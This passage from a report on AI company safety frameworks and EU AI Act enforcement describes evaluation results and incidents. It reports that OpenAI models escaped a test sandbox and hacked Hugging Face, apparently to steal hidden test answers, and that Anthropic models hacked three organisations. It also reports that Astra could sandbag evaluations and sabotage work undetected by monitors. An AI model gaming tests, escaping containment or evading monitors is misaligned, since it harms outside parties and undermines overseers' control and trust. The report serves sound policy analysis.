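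In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and automatically monitored every use of the model as an agent.

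OpenAI was already dealing with an accident from earlier that summer, when other unreleased models of its own had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

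OpenAI described the test results in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

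The company then had to judge its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps in very hard or impossible tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI added monitoring and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

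OpenAI decided that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) admitted that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected.

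The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, and the delays were expensive. But it doesn't define how low a risk must be to count as "sufficiently" small. Zach Stein-Perlman had pointed this out a year earlier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, arguing that without a required level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". A refusal rate of 91.5% may be high enough if several other safeguards back it up, or far too low against attackers who can try thousands of times. An outsider could not have predicted from the framework whether OpenAI would consider that rate high enough.

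OpenAI also controlled every step. Its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it.

It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who assess these risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The company denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks, and OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety.

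### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic defined the levels up to ASL-3 in detail and left the higher ones for later.

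Anthropic (2026) argues that this worked in some respects. The company built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet ASL-3, and rivals adopted broadly similar policies. But Anthropic found the thresholds harder to use than it had expected. Its models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

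Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table lists the main changes since 2023, including one from an earlier revision.

| Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|
| Evaluations every six months instead of three (2024) | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| No implied promise to pause alone (2026) | A company that pauses alone falls behind less responsible ones |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves becomes a recommendation to the whole industry (2026) | The strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company |
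| Safeguards specified only for the next capability level (2026) | Specifying them further ahead is "overly rigid" |
| A public roadmap of safety goals (2026) | Public goals push the company to act, as the old thresholds did |
| Risk Reports every three to six months (2026) | To show how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together |

Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund note that the new policy doesn't explain why. They consider the Risk Reports a real gain because the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

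OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing a model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards, but now judges whether safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk, the test that Astra passed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that safety would increasingly depend on "the right real-world safeguards", and that it wanted to focus more sharply on the most important risks. It also began to publish reports on how well its safeguards worked.

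OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could talk people into almost anything, because it no longer met the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". Safety experts were divided over the new framework as a whole, according to Fortune (2025).

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced another revision of its voluntary framework, explaining that capable models had become dangerous during training and internal testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI has a separate framework for its legal duties but still treats the voluntary one as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

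### Promises to pause, and what happens if rivals don't

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. By METR's count, only six of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors do.

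Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic widened the exceptions. At first it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it could consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the third, Anthropic starts with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

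Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. He also pointed out that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers made no similar commitments. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, which could also be true, since the exception was in a footnote.

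In 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Clauses like these are a reasonable response to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, since a company that pauses alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But the company that benefits from the exception also decides whether its rivals have been careless enough to justify it.

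Comparing a new model with those already on the market can also let risk build up gradually. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each dismisses a 10% increase over the existing risk as too small to matter. Total risk then rises by about 61%, because 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way, since several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

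Williams and Freund nevertheless think that dropping the promise openly was the best of Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they worry that other companies will follow its retreat without adopting the new reports.

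Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, accuses companies of planning to release models even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

OpenAI's pause in training shows that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the pause followed an attack on another company's systems and lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

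### What independent graders found

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and gave firm promises higher scores than discretionary ones.

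G42 scored 90% for outside audits because it promised one every year. Anthropic scored 75% because its roughly annual review checks whether it followed its procedures but not whether those procedures work. OpenAI scored 50% because it has outsiders test its safeguards but not audit whether it followed its framework.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although the Seoul commitments had asked for thresholds of intolerable risk. Companies had mostly defined dangerous abilities instead. The Seoul text allowed this, but such definitions do not specify how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

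The low scores are unsurprising, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Like the earlier scoring of the White House commitments, the study relies on what companies publish and can't show whether they follow it. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

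The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses companies more broadly. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern frameworks. The experts used public documents and a survey of the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
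|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both. Meta and Google DeepMind rank in a different order depending on the method, because Meta makes more explicit promises in its framework, while the institute also looks at evidence from outside the framework. Compared with the institute's previous grades, in December 2025, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell from D to F. The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pause.

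### Chinese companies

Eight of the companies that signed in Seoul had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three from China. In December 2024 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. METR's index cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, of how closely these commitments match the Seoul text.

Signing has not led to published rules here either. In the July 2026 index, Z.ai and Alibaba received D- for their safety frameworks and DeepSeek an F, and the institute told all three to publish a framework. It attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts, and criticized leaving safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

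That is partly a judgement about who should write the rules. A company that follows strict state rules could be as safe as one with a long framework of its own, and an index built around corporate documents could easily miss this. Alibaba also earned credit for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. But Chinese officials are likely to know less than developers about unreleased models, just as Western officials do. If companies publish no thresholds or test plans, outsiders also have less to check the companies' conduct against.

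### Whether anyone else could write these rules

The argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that a useful threshold describes an ability no model has yet, and the people who train the next model are the first to see that ability coming. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models did little more than chat. Within three years they were browsing the web, running code and carrying out long tasks on their own. A legislature that had fixed detailed thresholds in 2023 would have had to replace them quickly. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe later used the companies' frameworks as a basis for legal duties.

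Stelling and colleagues' results suggest that this argument applies to only part of a framework. They calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best passage from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. It would score only 39% on analysing risk, which suggests that nobody has good methods yet. It would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. Governance covers who decides, who audits and who can object, and high-risk industries have long had rules for these. Outsiders could therefore write most of the governance rules, even if only companies can write good capability thresholds.

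The objection is that a company that writes its own rules can change them just as they start to matter. Stelling and colleagues describe a clear example at xAI, whose draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI removed them from the final framework, which it published in August.

Anthropic has twice changed a rule at a similar moment. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then, the standard had made this exception only for insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

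On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this ability was becoming hard to rule out. If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to double the pace of AI progress.

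The timing does not prove bad faith. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It also keeps a public log of its revisions, often marking the changed text. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

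Even with a full log, the company alone decides whether its reasons are good enough. Anthropic has given up a little of that control. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and the duty to approve the reviewers. The trust had less say over changes to the policy itself under version 2.2, which only required Anthropic to consult it.

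## The European Code of Practice, from drafting to first enforcement

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily and could change them at any time. In August 2025, such safety work became a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice drafted with the companies' help describes in detail how they can do so. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

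### What the law left open

The Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models briefly and in broad terms. Article 53 requires a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from very advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity.

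These articles do not specify how many tests to run or which kinds of thieves the security has to stop. Legislators left such details to codes of practice, which Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to organise with help from providers and other experts. This is co-regulation in the modern sense, since the duties bind everyone but following the code is optional.

### Who wrote the code

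The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. About 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, copyright holders and campaign groups took part. After a first meeting in September 2024, the chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took written comments on each. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

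The chairs decided on the code's wording, so companies had less control over it than over their own safety frameworks. But model providers had more access than other participants, because the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs during the drafting, in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, criticized this arrangement in *Coded for privileged access* (2025). They argued that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could talk directly to the people writing the rules, while campaign groups in the large meetings could do little more than vote on which questions the chairs should answer. They concluded that the companies had used their access to weaken the text.

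The first half of this claim is not in dispute, because the Commission had announced the workshops in advance. One reason to hold them was that only the providers knew whether a proposed test was feasible or how their security worked. The second half, that access changed the text, is harder to establish, though one provision, on discrimination by AI models, did get weaker.

| Version | How the code treated discrimination |
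|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, but only where large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to a list of further risks that a provider could consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not on the main list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks |

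The third draft shortened the companies' list of compulsory risks, as the two groups' account would predict. But the drafters could also have removed discrimination for a legal reason, without any influence from lobbyists. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced abilities, and a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one can.

The final version also moved partly in the other direction. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft narrowed what they had agreed, and campaign groups made similar complaints. The chairs then again required providers to consider fundamental rights, although a provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. So people without access to the workshops also had some influence. The companies had better access, and at least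 one provision changed in their favor, but the drafts alone cannot show that the workshops caused the change.

Companies were also not the only source of pressure. In April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

### The complaint that the code asked too much

Companies meanwhile argued that the chairs were going beyond the law. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood, and Kent Walker, his counterpart at Google, called it a step in the wrong direction. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, said the final text still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. Days before its publication, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone major parts of the Act itself for two years.

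The complaint has some basis on outside testing. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require outsiders to do it, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The code requires outside evaluation by default for models with systemic risk. A provider can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

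That rule remained despite Google's criticism, which suggests that companies didn't get everything they wanted. The second exception could still cover many cases if few evaluators qualify. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence they need, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

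### What the three chapters require

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third only for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises each measure.

Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form about each model, covering its design, training data, computing and energy use, and approved uses. It keeps the form for at least ten years, gives it to the AI Office on request, and responds within 14 days to businesses that build on the model. The code encourages providers to publish this information but doesn't require them to publish most of it.

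The copyright chapter requires providers to collect only material they can lawfully access. They may not bypass paywalls, and they must obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated programs should not visit. They must also take steps to keep models from reproducing protected works, and give copyright holders a way to complain.

The safety and security chapter is by far the longest. It turns the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul into a set of specific tasks:

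1. The provider writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The framework has to be in place at least two weeks before the model's release.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of the model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
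3. It analyses each risk through evaluations, written scenarios and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers that it has defined in advance. At least one tier must describe a level that no model of its own has yet reached, and the provider must leave a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it, and then assesses the risk again. It may go ahead only once the risk is acceptable.
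6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release and updates it as the risks change.

The provider must also name the people responsible for each risk, protect whistleblowers and review its framework at least once a year. It must give enough independent researchers free access to its most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find.

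Several of these tasks address weaknesses that graders found in the companies' own frameworks, such as vagueness about how much risk a company would accept. The code requires providers to write down their criteria and give reasons for them, but each provider still chooses its own. A company could meet this part of the code by setting loose criteria and following them, unless the AI Office challenged its reasons. The public would struggle to notice, because providers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that is needed to reduce risk.

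The larger gain is that the AI Office receives the complete framework and the complete report on each model, whereas the graders had to work from what companies chose to put on their websites. A company can still revise its rules, but it must send the Office a record of the change and the reason for it.

### How quickly companies must report accidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty was unusual when it took effect. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The code replaces "undue delay" with deadlines.

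| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must send updates until the incident is over. The Commission has published a form for these reports. The law firm network act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against it.

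OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. If the same thing had happened to a European agency and counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code would have given OpenAI five days to report it. The code's separate requirement to monitor models might have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner, though the reporting deadline would not have.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

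About two dozen companies had signed by the time the duties took effect in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small European firms. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list.

Google signed with reservations. Walker wrote that the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, especially if it departed from EU copyright law or exposed trade secrets. Mistral signed too, although it had asked for the Act to be postponed.

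Meta refused to sign the code. Kaplan wrote in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The rule on outside testing gives that argument some support. But the Act still applied to Meta, which now faced a different uncertainty because it had to show in some other way that it met the same broad duties.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright rules an over-reach. The company therefore accepted the chapter with the most demanding work and rejected the two that most affect what it must disclose about its models and what data it may collect. For transparency and copyright, it has to satisfy the AI Office by other means.

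### What a signature is worth

Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office mainly checks whether a signatory follows the code. A company that hasn't signed must explain its own methods and persuade the Office that they are adequate, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more questions. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

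A company that follows the code can still face an investigation, and only the EU's courts can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission promised leniency in the first year to signatories that had not yet carried out every measure, as long as they were acting in good faith.

Signatories can join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. There they discuss how to apply the code consistently, comment on the Office's planned guidance and exchange views on new technical developments. The taskforce can't punish anyone or change the Act, but it gives companies a continuing say in what the code's vague phrases mean in practice. This influence deserves the same scrutiny as the drafting workshops, because guidance can narrow a duty without a change to the text.

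Technical standards are eventually meant to replace the code. The Commission requests a standard, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write it through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Their members are the national standards organisations of European countries, which send experts to the committee and vote on the result. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, which is stronger protection than the code offers. JTC 21 began with standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, rather than for frontier models. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Replacing the code with a standard would therefore move the drafting from independent chairs to a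 committee in which industry has more seats than any other group.

### A year of persuasion

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had legal duties but the AI Office had no power to enforce them. The Office could "engage informally" until 2 August 2026 and could compel providers after that, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The AI Office's main tool was the "technical compliance dialogue", a series of exchanges in which the Office asks a provider how it is meeting its duties and clears up open questions. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the Office still prefers to start with these dialogues and uses its formal powers if they don't settle its concerns. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers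 in the EU, describes the Office's approach in that first year as very cooperative.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best with severe penalties behind it, and in this first year the AI Office had none.

The dispute over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, shows how much depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide Mythos. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting about the model's risks with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to share the model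 in June, after the EU had sought it for months.

The approaching deadline may have helped persuade Anthropic, but public criticism and the company's own plans could also explain the timing. The EU waited months to examine a model whose dangers it considered urgent.

### What the AI Office can do now

On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

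Regulators can also fine a company for obstruction. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation was "finable on its own". A regulator can therefore fine a company for hiding evidence even if it can't yet prove that the company's safeguards are inadequate.

The Office cannot yet enforce the rules against models released before August 2025, because providers have until August 2027 to make them comply. Frontier developers have already replaced most of those models.

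The Office has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. These channels could give it information that providers would prefer to keep private.

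Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office. Forty people can read the reports providers send in, but they could not search company logs on the scale of OpenAI's own review.

### The first requests

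The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler writes that they were less simple than their title. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked how companies protected their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release.

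Virkkunen said, without naming companies, that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. She said the Office had not written to all of them because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Cooperation in the first year may therefore have spared some companies a formal request.

The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright law, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. A year after the duty began, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none. Informal dialogue had evidently not been enough for a simple duty that anyone can check on a company's website, so it is hard to be confident that it worked better for the duties that outsiders can't check.

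If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer.

### Two companies' agents break into other organisations

By the time the Office sent those requests, two of the code's best-known signatories had reported serious accidents.

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, two models broke out of the test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked into the systems of the American company Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that they were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the hidden answers. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented".

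Days later, on 31 July, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Here too, a model had been able to reach the internet from a test.

Both companies disclosed these events before the AI Office had the power to make them do so. OpenAI told both the public and the Office. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, as reported in Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies then handed over documents voluntarily.

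The AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the German news agency dpa reported on the demand made to the two companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control.

The Office has not published its reasons for finding the documents inadequate, but its questions indicate what was missing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Office asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Without knowing whether EU organisations were affected, the Office could not easily establish that the breaches fell within its remit.

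According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the requests to leading developers also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A company describing an accident can focus on what the model did, but a regulator also needs to know whether the company's ordinary precautions were good enough, which is much less comfortable for the company to discuss.

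More broadly, the panel members told Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can punish either company, because both break-ins happened during tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Legislators included this exemption to leave laboratories free to experiment.

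Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said its drafters had never foreseen agents escaping from tests, and he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted that the Office would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

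The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains it. The exemption covers testing before release and makes no exception for tests that harm outsiders. It does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to reach Hugging Face.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that a second approach would be to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The code supports this approach because signatories agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to activities the Act leaves out.

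The Commission would probably have a stronger case if a company later released a model that had escaped, because the company would then have to show that its risk assessment had taken the escape into account. The lawyers who spoke to Euronews assumed that the two OpenAI models in the incident were not yet on the EU market, but The Next Web identified one of them as Sol, the company's flagship. If a version of Sol was already on sale there, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption.

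Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. If they are right about the breach, the law already required OpenAI's notice to the AI Office, although the Office could not have punished OpenAI for failing to report in July.

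The Act's definition of a serious incident helps explain the second point. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent could break into a company, read some files and leave without causing any of these. The Medicare breach might not have qualified. A regulator would still want to hear about such an incident, because it shows that the agent's developer can't contain its models, and the next escape could do more damage.

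### Where the case stood in December 2026

During the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for still more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. More than three months after the companies' first disclosures, the Commission still had to ask them how many times their agents had escaped.

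Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in an open letter to use every power in the Act if necessary, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims such as how much computing power a company used or how its model performed in tests.

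On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

Opening an investigation would not lead quickly to a fine. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out the procedure. It lets a company see the Commission's file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. The companies could also challenge a fine in the EU's courts, where judges would have to decide whether the exemption for testing still applies once a model has broken into someone else's computers.

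## State laws that turned company pledges into duties

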